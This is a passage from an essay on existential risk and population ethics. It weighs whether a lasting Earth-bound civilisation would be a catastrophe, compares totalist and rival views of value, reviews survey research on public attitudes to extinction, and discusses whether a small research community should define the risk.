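His proposed goal is viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes as a halfway stage from which society can reach something close to the best feasible future, even if nobody yet knows what that is. The essay compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground. The Long Reflection is one possible form of viatopia. MacAskill wrote the essay with superintelligent AI in mind, because he thinks people will face many enormous decisions at once when it arrives.

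MacAskill borrows an idea from Rawls to explain what higher ground would be. Primary goods, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth, are things that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests there are also *societal* primary goods, which would benefit a society whatever future its people were aiming for. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also wants a society that keeps many futures possible and encourages people to reflect on their values.

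The monk can accept peace and a low risk of catastrophe, but he may regard abundance and technological capability as temptations that make a good life less likely. A citizen can give away wealth she doesn't want, but a society can't as easily opt out of a technology once some of its members are using it. MacAskill also wants viatopia's structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. That would lock in part of the future, even if the purpose is to leave people free to change their minds about the rest.

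The commitment to particular values is more explicit in these essays than in Ord's definition. MacAskill and Forethought still don't say what the best future is, but they say what a society should have while it looks for it, and the monk can tell which of those things he would reject.

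## Would a lasting Earth-bound civilisation be a failure?

Suppose humanity ends war and poverty and lives sustainably on Earth for a billion years. People raise children, write music and argue about philosophy. They never settle another world, and the last of them die peacefully when the ageing Sun makes the Earth too hot to live on. This case is a harder test of neutrality than the plateau after the satellite war, because no disaster keeps these people on Earth and their society is about as good as one there can be.

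A lasting Earth-bound civilisation can count as permanent stagnation, one of the four classes of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's 2013 scheme. Cremer and Kemp apply this verdict both to a civilisation whose technology levels off and to one that never spreads beyond Earth, but the two differ. Technological maturity is a set of capabilities, so people who were able to settle the galaxy but preferred not to would not have stagnated in Bostrom's sense. Anyone who calls their future a catastrophe has to explain why staying on Earth was bad. The usual answer is that it prevented a vast number of possible people from ever living.

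### How many lives?

Bostrom's 2013 paper contains a well-known estimate for the Earth. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, then the future holds

10⁹ people × 10⁷ centuries = 10¹⁶ lives

Cremer and Kemp credit the same figure to Jason Matheney, who offered it as a low estimate. It is an estimate of how many people could live, which may be far more than the number who probably will. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates the expected number. He assumes 11 billion lives a century for a million years and gets at least 10¹⁴, which is still a thousand times as many people as have ever lived.

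The largest figure comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted in *How big is the cosmic endowment*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Bostrom imagines self-replicating probes that travel at up to 99 per cent of the speed of light and reach some 10²⁰ stars before the expansion of the universe carries the rest away. If one star in ten has a planet that can house a billion people for a billion years, that makes 10³⁵ lives. Computers could hold far more. By surrounding the stars with solar collectors, a civilisation could perform about 10⁸⁵ computing operations in total. Simulating one person for a hundred subjective years takes about 10²⁷, so there could be

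10⁸⁵ ÷ 10²⁷ = 10⁵⁸ lives

| Larger future | Estimate by | Lives | What 10¹⁶ lives on Earth amount to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological people throughout the Solar System | Newberry | 10²⁷ | One part in 10¹¹ |
| Biological people around the stars within reach | Bostrom | 10³⁵ | One part in 10¹⁹ |
| Simulated people powered by the same stars | Bostrom | 10⁵⁸ | One part in 10⁴² |

If value is the sum of welfare and all these lives are equally good, a billion years of just civilisation on Earth would achieve one part in 10⁴² of what humanity could have had. Bostrom represents the happiness of each simulated life as a teardrop, and writes that the tears could refill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. At one teardrop per life, the happiness of everyone in the Earth-bound future would fill a reservoir.

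With a ratio of 10⁴², a totalist can't dismiss the satellite war just because she thinks expansion is unlikely. Suppose the only alternatives are Bostrom's largest future and a billion years on Earth. By Greaves's formula, with α at 0.9, an event that rules out expansion is an existential catastrophe if expansion previously had a chance of more than about one in 10⁴¹. Nobody could reasonably be confident that the chance was lower than that.

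These figures depend on being able to count future minds in human lives. Newberry says he assumes this is possible, even over cosmological timescales. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post doubts it, because digital minds might be copyable and almost immortal, or might form swarms in which no individual is the main bearer of value. But excluding digital minds only reduces the ratio to 10¹⁹, so a totalist would reach the same verdict.

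### If value doesn't grow with numbers

The verdict can change completely if value has a ceiling. One simple formula with this property is

v(n) = n ÷ (n + k)

where n is the number of good lives and k is the number at which value reaches half its maximum. If k is 10¹⁵, the Earth-bound future achieves 91 per cent of the maximum, and all the stars within reach could add only the remaining 9 per cent. But if k is 10³⁰, it achieves only one part in 10¹⁴. So a ceiling helps only if it is low enough for the people of one planet to get near it.

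It also matters what the ceiling applies to. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a ceiling on the value of the whole universe, which may already contain vast numbers of alien civilisations. If so, anything humanity adds is a tiny fraction of the total, and value rises almost in proportion to the number of good lives added. If 10⁷⁰ good lives exist elsewhere, adding 10⁵⁸ more still does about 10⁴² times as much good as adding 10¹⁶. To avoid this, the ceiling has to apply to the difference humanity makes.

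Suppose there is a limit to how much happiness can add to a civilisation's value and an equal limit to how much misery can subtract, and that one flourishing star system has enough happiness to get more than halfway to the first limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a civilisation spread over 10²² stars in which only one part in 10²² goes badly. That is a star system's worth of misery, enough to get more than halfway to the second limit, so the civilisation achieves less than half of the value it could have had. They use the example to show how hard it is to achieve most of the possible value on such a view. The view also implies that a single happy planet with almost no suffering could be better than the enormous civilisation.

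One can avoid this result by subtracting the misery from the happiness before applying the ceiling, but MacAskill and Moorhouse find that odd too. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, the total would be no better than extinction, yet adding one flourishing planet would make the future achieve most of the value possible. This is a real problem, but a defender may think it less serious than calling a billion just years almost worthless.

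Other people care about how good lives are, not how many there are. Suppose that people on Earth have a welfare of 80 and simulated people would have 100. On a view that counts only average welfare, the larger future is better by a quarter, not by a factor of 10⁴². If simulated people would have a welfare of only 5, the Earth-bound future is far better. On a critical-level view, lives below some positive level of welfare, say 10, make the outcome worse, so a future full of those simulated lives would be worse than extinction.

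Caring about quality doesn't always favour staying on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the best possible experiences may be far better than any humans have had. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. They doubt that he meant it literally, but wonder what larger and more complex minds might feel. If they are right, people who remain biologically human might miss almost everything worthwhile, however many of them there are.

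Some kinds of value don't increase with quantity. A string quartet would not sound better with four hundred players, and two just societies are not twice as just as one. Someone who judges a civilisation by how well its parts fit together can admire the Earth-bound one without measuring it against a future of 10⁵⁸ lives.

### Very good, but far from the best

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't start from totalism, but they still think a future most people would call wonderful may fall far short of the best. They assign extinction a value of 0 and a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. Any other future has value p if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. They call a future "mostly great" if its value is more than 0.5.

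So anyone who says that the Earth-bound billion years are worth less than half as much as the best feasible future must think that a coin toss between that future and extinction is better than the certainty of those years. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. They add that someone could think such a gamble better but still wrong to take, because it risks other people's lives.

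They nonetheless conclude that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. One reason is that a single flaw can ruin a future that its inhabitants enjoy. They think the suffering of farmed animals today may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being, although most people live comfortably with it. A future society could make similar mistakes about digital minds, or about what makes a life go well. A civilisation's small size could be another such flaw, and its inhabitants might never notice it.

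To illustrate this, they give each future five independent scores between 0 and 1, for things such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, and multiply the scores to get the future's value. If every score is equally likely, the average score is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03. The best future in a thousand gets about 0.48. But multiplying the scores is itself a judgement about value. Averaging them instead gives the typical future 0.5 and the best in a thousand about 0.87, so the typical future is more than half as good as the best in a thousand.

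The product model also doesn't penalise Earth-bound civilisations in particular. If size is one of the five factors, a small, happy society does badly on size, but a galactic civilisation whose people are not free also does badly on one of the other factors.

A more important assumption is that a moral view can rank any two prospects and express the ranking in numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly set aside views on which some futures are incomparable and views that reject impartial goodness, though they say they don't consider these views unreasonable. But many people who would call the Earth-bound future a success hold such views, so a survey that leaves them out can't show that most reasonable people should be fussy.

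Moral uncertainty doesn't clearly strengthen the case for an Earth-bound future either. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone who divides her belief equally between three views. On one, value has no ceiling and their common-sense utopia, confined to the Solar System, is worth 0.0001. On the other two, it is worth 0.8. The average is 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. But this method assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this method would then have had to give the view without a ceiling less than a billionth of its earlier weight, which MacAskill and Moorhouse find absurd. They prefer methods that give this view more influence over choices between good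 futures, and those methods make small futures look worse.

### Other accounts of a good future

The political scientist Daniel Deudney's case for staying on Earth doesn't depend on an unusual theory of value. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that settling space would itself endanger humanity, and he calls extinction caused by expansion "astrocide". He expects independent worlds to be highly prone to total war because they would have no common government. Settlers would need the ability to move asteroids, which they could also use to make "planetoid bombs" millions of times more destructive than all nuclear weapons. They would also diverge into different species, which would give them more reasons to fight.

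Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*, a review of Deudney's book, reports that he lists six threats that expansion would make more likely. One is "hierarchy enablement". Deudney fears that relations among the colonies, and between the colonies and Earth, would encourage totalitarian government.

He would replace expansion with a space programme devoted to arms control and the security of the Earth. He wants humanity to give up settling Mars and the asteroids, though he has indicated that he doesn't mean forever. He thinks people have to be safe from war and tyranny before they can flourish in any other way. A totalist could accept all of this and conclude that humanity should wait until it can expand safely. Astrocide would also be an existential catastrophe on any of the usual definitions, so people can use the concept of existential catastrophe to argue against settling space as well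 as for it.

A reviewer in The New Atlantis finds each of Deudney's arguments strong but thinks that together they lead to so much caution that almost any action or inaction would be unacceptable. For example, the technology that could steer an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer one towards it.

Steady-state economists disagree with expansionists about what prosperity is. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill argued that if capital and population stopped growing, there would be "as much room for improving the Art of Living" as before. Mill, a utilitarian, thought such a state would be a considerable improvement on the England of his day. Herman Daly, who revived the idea in the 1970s, described an economy that keeps its population and stock of goods constant, at a level sufficient for a good life, while using as little material and energy as possible. Advocates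 of degrowth, such as Jason Hickel, want rich countries to use less energy and material first, in ways that also reduce inequality. They all hold that people flourish when they have enough, and that further progress comes mainly from culture, leisure and fairer institutions.

A steady-state society doesn't have to stagnate in Bostrom's sense. Daly wanted to limit the physical size of the economy but not knowledge, so his society could in principle keep inventing until it reached technological maturity. Like totalists, Daly cares about the number of lives across all generations, but he requires that everyone have enough. In *Beyond Growth* (1996), he proposed aiming for sufficient wealth for the largest number of people that the Earth can support over time. If other planets could support people equally well, the same aim would seem to favour settling them.

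The philosopher Hans Jonas has a different reason to be content with humanity as it is. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argues that we must act in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". His model is a parent's responsibility for a newborn child, which arises from the child's mere existence. Jonas thinks we owe it to the idea of humanity to ensure that there continue to be people who can take responsibility for what they do. He doesn't base this duty on the rights of particular future people, since they don't exist yet. He concludes that nobody may gamble with the existence or nature of humanity as a whole, however great the possible gain, and that when forecasts conflict, we should give more weight to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss.

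The Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch expected true humanity to appear only in a future utopia. Jonas replied that genuine human beings have existed all along, with all their greatness and misery. If he is right, people in the Earth-bound civilisation don't fail at anything by remaining human. But his demand that humanity continue permanently might oblige them to build ships and leave in the last million years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

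In *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'* (2020), Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury object to treating one imagined future as everybody's. They argue that many Western writers on global catastrophe claim to speak for humanity but are concerned with the future of white societies. They contrast this work with the futures imagined by Black and Indigenous writers and other writers of colour, who often start from the fact that colonisers have already destroyed their peoples' worlds. Bostrom noted in 2002 that genocide had annihilated several Indian nations, but he classed this as a local risk, not an existential one.

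The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte writes that some Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. His account of flourishing centres on "collective continuance", a community's capacity to adapt to change so that its members can keep living well. This capacity depends on relationships of trust and responsibility among people, and between people and the animals, plants and waters around them. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu describes a related Akan idea that the living owe it to their ancestors to leave the land in good condition for their descendants.

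For both philosophers, a future goes well if people keep up the relationships they have inherited, which 10⁵⁸ strangers living in computers would not do. By this standard, a billion years on Earth could be a great success, but it could also be a failure if one people had formed the peaceful global civilisation by absorbing all the others.

Not everyone outside the West, or oppressed by Western societies, wants to stay on Earth. In *Parable of the Sower* (1993), a novel by the Black American writer Octavia Butler, a teenager founds a religion whose followers hope to settle among the stars.

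### What expansionists can reply

Expansionists can point out that staying on Earth is dangerous, which is a reason to leave however many future people there would be. *Philosophy Against the Present*, an essay critical of longtermism, quotes the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan, who calls anything other than expanding outward "a definite death sentence". Newberry writes that the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, and he considers a million years a reasonable estimate of how long humanity could expect to last if nature were the only threat.

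At a constant risk of one in a million a year, the chance of surviving for a billion years is about 1 in 10⁴³⁴. To have an even chance, people would need to reduce the risk to about one in 1.4 billion a year. So an Earth-bound civilisation that lasts this long can't be a simple one, unless it is extraordinarily lucky. It has to detect and deflect asteroids and survive the largest volcanic eruptions for longer than animals have existed.

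Settling other planets would protect people from almost all known natural catastrophes, because these affect only the Earth, but whether it would also protect them from each other is less clear. In *Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel says humanity couldn't survive a million years of existential risk at 1 in 100 per century. Replying to readers, he suggests that the most plausible way to keep the risk permanently low is for people to spread out among stars so far apart that one disaster can't reach them all. But he also reports Ord's view that settling the Solar System or a few nearby stars wouldn't be enough.

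These arguments give us reason to expect an Earth-bound future to be shorter, but they don't show that it would be a failure if it lasted a billion years. An expanding civilisation will also end when it runs out of usable energy, and we don't normally think a good life of ninety years failed because it ended.

Another reply is that people can stay on Earth without giving up the larger future, as long as they keep the knowledge and freedom to leave. If galaxies kept moving out of reach at the rate Ord estimates, less than a fifth of those now reachable would be lost in a billion years, though many stars would burn out in the meantime. A totalist therefore has much less reason to object to people who stay for 900 million years and then leave than to people who can never leave.

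People might never leave Earth. Some forty million generations might each freely decide to stay, without deciding for the next. A totalist would regard the result as an almost total waste. But people could have left at any time until the end, so they kept their potential and didn't use it in the way the totalist wanted. A defender of neutrality can therefore say that a freely chosen Earth-bound future isn't an existential catastrophe, even by totalist values. This defence doesn't cover an Earth-bound civilisation that could never have left, which Bostrom's scheme still puts in the same category as extinction.

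Expansionists can also propose that some people stay on Earth while others leave. *Philosophy Against the Present* asks who would want to live on a planet without the Earth's natural diversity and human company. Anyone who wouldn't want to, including the Benedictine monk, could stay here while the engineer goes to Mars.

But people who leave can affect those who stay. If Deudney is right, the engineer's descendants might threaten the monastery with asteroids. If the first settlers can keep whatever they claim, little may be left for anyone who follows later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that from some environmentalist and suffering-focused perspectives, settling most of the stars would be a moral catastrophe however people divided them up. Yet keeping the engineer at home would take an authority as powerful and as dangerous as one that enforced the Long Reflection. A decision to stay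 is also much easier to reverse than a decision to go, because people on Earth can still launch ships next century, while nobody can catch up with a probe that left long ago at 99 per cent of the speed of light.

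## What do people outside the field value in humanity's future?

Most people have never had to say whether humanity would waste its potential by spending a billion years on Earth. Cremer and Kemp think few would give the techno-utopian answer that it would. They also think that evidence about what people believe should constrain theoretical work on existential risk, and that experts need strong arguments for dismissing the public's moral intuitions. Psychologists have begun to collect such evidence, mostly through online surveys in Britain and the United States.

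### Is extinction uniquely bad?

Setiya's comparison of peace, the death of nearly everyone and extinction goes back to Parfit, who expected most people to think the difference between the first two was greater. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested this expectation by asking people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. Most participants ranked them in that order, and were then asked which difference in badness was greater, that between the first two outcomes or that between the last two.

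Someone who counts only deaths will choose the first difference, which involves four times as many deaths as the second. The researchers describe people who choose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

They randomly assigned each of 1,251 British participants one of five versions of the question, and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. For each group, the table shows the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who gave the expected ranking.

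| Version of the question | British | American | Oxford students | Existential risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| A reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors go on to a very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

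The first row is the best evidence that people drawn to the field differ from everyone else. But the groups in the last column are small, and the figure of 86 per cent comes from only 28 people. Schubert and colleagues recruited these participants through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, so they are supporters of the cause and not necessarily scholars who write about it.

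The other rows suggest that many people choose the first difference because they are thinking about the victims. More people see extinction as a different kind of loss when the victims are zebras, or when the catastrophe causes sterility and nobody dies, although the sterility result was not statistically significant in the American sample. Reminding people that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe has a similar effect.

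Describing a very good future had the largest effect. Participants read that humanity would live for a very long time in a world "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or sadness. This could describe the Earth-bound civilisation, since it doesn't mention other planets or posthumans, and humanity recovers only to its original size after the smaller catastrophe. Participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, which would matter to someone who, like Frick, values humanity for its own sake. So the 77 per cent includes people who care about losing a good future, but nobody can tell how many of them are totalists.

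The public and the field may also disagree partly about facts. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that participants expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, and that those who expected a better future thought extinction worse. Someone who shares all of Ord's values but not his optimism about the future could therefore give the same answer as the British majority.

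### Are more happy people better?

According to totalism, adding a happy person always makes the world better, however many people it already contains. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments that tested ideas like this with 5,776 Americans. In one, 157 people imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, and rated the effect of adding one more person on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). On average, they rated adding an extremely happy person 5.1 and adding an extremely unhappy one 3.1. So on average they didn't share Narveson's view that making happy people is neutral.

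A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, suspects that participants were thinking of the new person's effects on parents and society. A second experiment, with 369 people, partly addresses this concern. Some of them imagined adding a happy person to an empty world, where nobody else could benefit, and their average rating was 5.6.

Other participants considered adding the same person to a world of 10 billion, and their average rating was only 4.7. A totalist would see no difference between the two cases. Answers departed further from totalism when participants chose between whole civilisations. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to imagine pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years, with several Earth-like planets and no shortage of resources. In the happy version, everyone's life was full of "bliss and joy" and one civilisation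 was ten times the size of the other. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

| Choice | Average answer |
|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 people | 5.1 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.3 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.7 |

When asked for the ideal size of a happy civilisation, participants gave a median answer of 1.5 million people, fewer than live in many cities today. Some still worried about crowding, although the instructions had ruled it out, so their answers may not reflect their values alone.

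In another experiment, 213 people compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at the maximum happiness level of 100 with larger, less happy ones. They preferred 100,000 people at level 90 and were roughly indifferent when the level was 70. At level 50, they preferred the original thousand even to a billion people with 500,000 times the total happiness.

These answers don't form a rival theory that the field could adopt instead. Participants gave weight to both total and average welfare, and the weight they gave the average sometimes led to very strange judgements. Given a population of 1,000 people in extreme misery, they thought on average that it was better to add another 1,000 people who were also in terrible misery, but slightly less of it, because this raised average welfare. Few philosophers would defend that judgement, and it is almost certainly wrong even though it was common among participants.

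People's answers also depend on how researchers describe the choice. When happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness like torture, participants wanted about 75 per cent of a population to be happy before they thought it better for that world to exist than not. The figure fell to 62 per cent when both were mild and equally intense. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that people required far more, about 100 happy people for each unhappy one, when they imagined pressing a button to create a new world. The centre, which campaigns for giving priority to suffering, suggests that people might be just as cautious about populating other planets. In The Unjournal's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, the evaluator Stijn Bruers expects views about adding people to depend on which populations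 people can choose between, and is only weakly confident that people in general reject neutrality.

### How much priority should extinction have?

People can think extinction would be bad without thinking that preventing it should come first. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports four American studies and one Chinese study. In three of the five, between 66 and 70 per cent of participants said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, fewer than 10 per cent said it would be good, and the rest, between a fifth and just over a quarter, chose "neither good nor bad". So the assumption in Greaves's formula that early extinction would be an enormous loss seems to have majority support, though not everyone who calls extinction bad will think the loss enormous.

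In one study, 63 per cent of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. In another, 251 Americans ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The question in the first study mentioned no other issues, which made it easier to agree that extinction mattered most.

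The low ranking is weak evidence that the public rejects longtermism, though Cremer and Kemp might take it that way. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent. For a population of eight billion, that is 400 million expected deaths. Even someone who gave no weight to future generations would have reason to rank such a risk above homelessness, as long as governments could do something about it. In the first study, 92 per cent of participants thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. The ranking may show only that people don't combine probabilities and stakes in this way.

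In an experiment with 1,000 participants, Coleman and colleagues asked half of them to consider a risk to a city of a million people before they considered extinction. This lowered the median probability at which they would make extinction the top priority from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but it didn't change how they divided resources between extinction and other issues. In a second experiment, with 568 participants, those who had 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value gave extinction no higher priority than those who had none. Both experiments used a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risk). The comparison group in the first experiment averaged +0.54 and the untrained group in the second averaged −0.68, so even the direction of people's preference is unstable.

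Participants given a list of reasons why extinction would be bad most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. The first two are close to Ord's argument that we owe it to our ancestors to hand on what they left us. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports that people preferred a humanity that lasts longer with fewer people at a time, such as a million people for 300,000 years, to a shorter-lived and more populous one. A totalist would be indifferent if both futures contained the same number of equally happy lives. The researchers suggest that people want humanity to continue for reasons beyond anyone's welfare.

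Many people also favour those alive now over future people. SoGive, an organisation that analyses charities, commissioned the study *Older people may place less moral value on the far future*. Depending on the comparison, between 47 and 61 per cent of respondents gave more weight to prioritising present people than to treating future people as equals, and between 18 and 34 per cent did the reverse.

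### Philosophers and transhumanists

Cremer and Kemp also cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories on which only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. They infer that fewer still are utilitarians, and even fewer total utilitarians. The inference is sound, but a definition of catastrophe has to assume at most totalism, which philosophers can accept without being utilitarians. A newer survey might give a different figure for consequentialism and still not show how many philosophers are totalists. Cremer and Kemp add that philosophers have no consensus on moral theory. If so, a definition tied to one of totalism's rivals might be just as unrepresentative of philosophers' views.

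Their other figure comes from a 2007 survey by the World Transhumanist Association, which received 760 responses from its members. Ninety per cent of the respondents were men, and the median age was between 30 and 33. This is good evidence that the association's membership was narrow at the time, but the survey is nearly two decades old, and people can hold transhumanist beliefs without joining an association. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people in the wider public would accept some or all of those beliefs. For example, someone who would take a drug to live to 200 in good health agrees with part of transhumanism, even if they have never heard the word.

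### Who answered, and what they were asked

"Humanity's potential" concerns everyone, but nearly all of these participants were British or American. The Chinese study had 143 participants after the researchers removed 59 who failed an attention check. The answers were close to the American ones: 70 per cent called extinction bad, and the median participant would make preventing it the top priority at a probability of 40 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in the matching American study. This is a reason to doubt that concern about extinction is peculiarly Western, but 143 members of an online panel can't represent China, let alone Nigeria or Brazil. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) weighted its responses to represent British adults, but it covers the dangers people have in mind rather than the futures they want.

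The experiments by Schubert, Caviola and Coleman also leave out the issues on which techno-utopian values are most distinctive. The researchers didn't ask participants whether humanity should settle space, whether people should redesign their bodies and minds, whether a digital person's happiness counts as much as anyone else's, or whether a decent but permanent plateau would be a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp may well be right that few people would see such a plateau as a catastrophe, but they offer this as a judgement about what is likely, and these experiments don't test it.

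### Would people change their minds?

Schubert and colleagues warn that participants' first answers may not be their considered views. Participants who did better on a test of whether people check their intuitive answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Caviola and colleagues asked some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to "think long and hard". When the choice was between 1,000 people at happiness level 100 and 100,000 at level 70, the intuitive group leaned towards the smaller population, averaging 3.5, and the reflective group leaned slightly towards the larger, averaging 4.2. Both groups still preferred the 1,000 people at level 100 to a billion at level 50.

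These experiments are weak evidence for the totalist conclusion that people come round to totalism as they think harder. The shift was small, and training in expected value produced no comparable change in priorities. Careful thinkers can also move towards a mistake, especially if multiplying numbers feels more rigorous to them than asking whether the numbers measure anything important. Participants reflected for only a few more moments, alone with an online questionnaire. They didn't hear from a monk, a totalist or someone whose people had already lost their world, as they might in a citizens' assembly, and nobody asked them to defend their answer to a person who disagreed.

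## Does a small research community have the right to define the risk?

Psychologists were studying disputes over the meaning of "risk" before existential risk had a name. In *Risk*, a guide written for a committee of the US National Research Council, Fischhoff says that the choice of definition can affect policy debates, spending on safety and the distribution of political power. In *The Risk Game*, Slovic concludes that defining risk is "an exercise in power", because whoever controls the definition controls which solution looks rational.

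Both use an example from Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson. Between 1950 and 1970, coal mines became much safer as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous as measured by accidental deaths per miner. Fischhoff explains the difference by higher productivity. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 miners dig a million tons a year and two die. Later, with better machines, 500 miners dig the same amount and an average of 1.1 die. Deaths per million tons fell from 2 to 1.1, but deaths per thousand miners rose from 2 to 2.2. Crouch and Wilson suggest that a government that needs a certain amount of coal will prefer the first measure and a union leader the second.

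Definitions of catastrophe can change priorities in the same way. A government might be able to act against only one of three threats. A natural pandemic has a 10 per cent chance of killing 100 million people, after which humanity would recover. An engineered pathogen has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people. The satellite war has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and would kill nobody but confine humanity to Earth. The last column shows the expected loss, as a share of the loss from extinction, according to the values of a totalist who thinks expansion into space is as likely as not.

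| Threat | Expected deaths | Chance of extinction | Expected loss of potential for this totalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 10 million | 0 | Almost none |
| Engineered pathogen | 8 million | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Satellite war | 0 | 0 | About 1% |

Each measure puts a different threat first, although the probabilities stay the same.

How people group dangers also matters. Fischhoff notes that grouping can turn a set of minor hazards into a major social problem. For example, lead in the environment may seem worth worrying about even when the lead solder in tuna tins does not. Porter and Gibbons give a one-in-a-billion chance that an exploding star will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century, but point out that the total risk from all sources may still be worryingly high. Ord's estimate of one in six is a total of this kind, so someone who rejected some of his examples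 of existential catastrophe might arrive at a lower figure.

Slovic says there is no such thing as "real" or "objective" risk, though he accepts that the dangers are real. Critics of the existential risk field can make the weaker claim that ranking an asteroid impact above or below a permanent plateau depends on values, even though the chance of an impact doesn't.

### The objection in steps

The democratic-legitimacy objection is that a definition guiding decisions for all of humanity needs wider authorisation than a small group of researchers can give it. One can reconstruct the argument as follows:

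1. A definition of existential risk depends on judgements about which futures are worth protecting.
2. The definition influences what governments and donors do.
3. What they do about existential risk affects everybody.
4. The people who set the definition are few and unrepresentative.
5. A small and unrepresentative group shouldn't settle contested questions of value for everybody without wider authorisation.

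It follows that such a group shouldn't set the definition without wider authorisation.

The argument depends on the fifth premise, which is easy to overlook, because the others describe how expertise often works. Epidemiologists, for example, are also few and unrepresentative, and their definitions influence public spending. We usually accept this because we think they are answering factual questions, or because elected politicians can overrule them. The third premise is hard to deny, and the first is true of every definition that includes more than extinction, but the second and fourth need evidence.

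### Influence and concentration

Cremer and Kemp borrow the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group that has decision-making power and that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. They think existential risk studies meets this definition. Most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. Much of its money comes from millionaires and billionaires, who often also advise its institutions. Cremer and Kemp name, among others, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose essays on the "most important century" strongly echo the techno-utopian approach.

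As evidence of influence, they report that Boris Johnson referred to Ord and existential risks when he was prime minister. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has passed advice from leading scholars in the field to the government. Its report *Future Proof* repeated Ord's recommendation to support research into making advanced AI safe.

The field's institutions have changed since Cremer and Kemp first wrote. The FTX Future Fund, a large new funder, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange that paid for it. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and Ord had worked, in April 2024. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. These changes did not obviously make the field's funding less concentrated, since losing one large donor leaves researchers more dependent on the others. The institute's definitions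 also remain in books, reports and grant applications.

This is good evidence that the field has influence, but weaker evidence that its *definition* does. A prime minister who mentions existential risk may only be worried about pandemics. If everyone in the field replaced "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" with "human extinction", engineered pathogens, nuclear war and advanced AI would all stay on the field's list of risks, and donors might hardly change their grants.

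The definition probably makes more difference to disasters that humanity would survive. Cremer and Kemp say that, on Bostrom's view, work on these could count as "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". They think Ord is more moderate, because he would spend something on large catastrophes that make an existential one more likely. But they say he concentrates on supervolcanoes, although smaller eruptions could also be catastrophic if they damaged vulnerable infrastructure. They would also rather researchers asked how much climate change adds to the overall risk than whether it is an existential risk. They complain that some of the publications concluding it isn't, one of them a Google Doc, were not peer reviewed.

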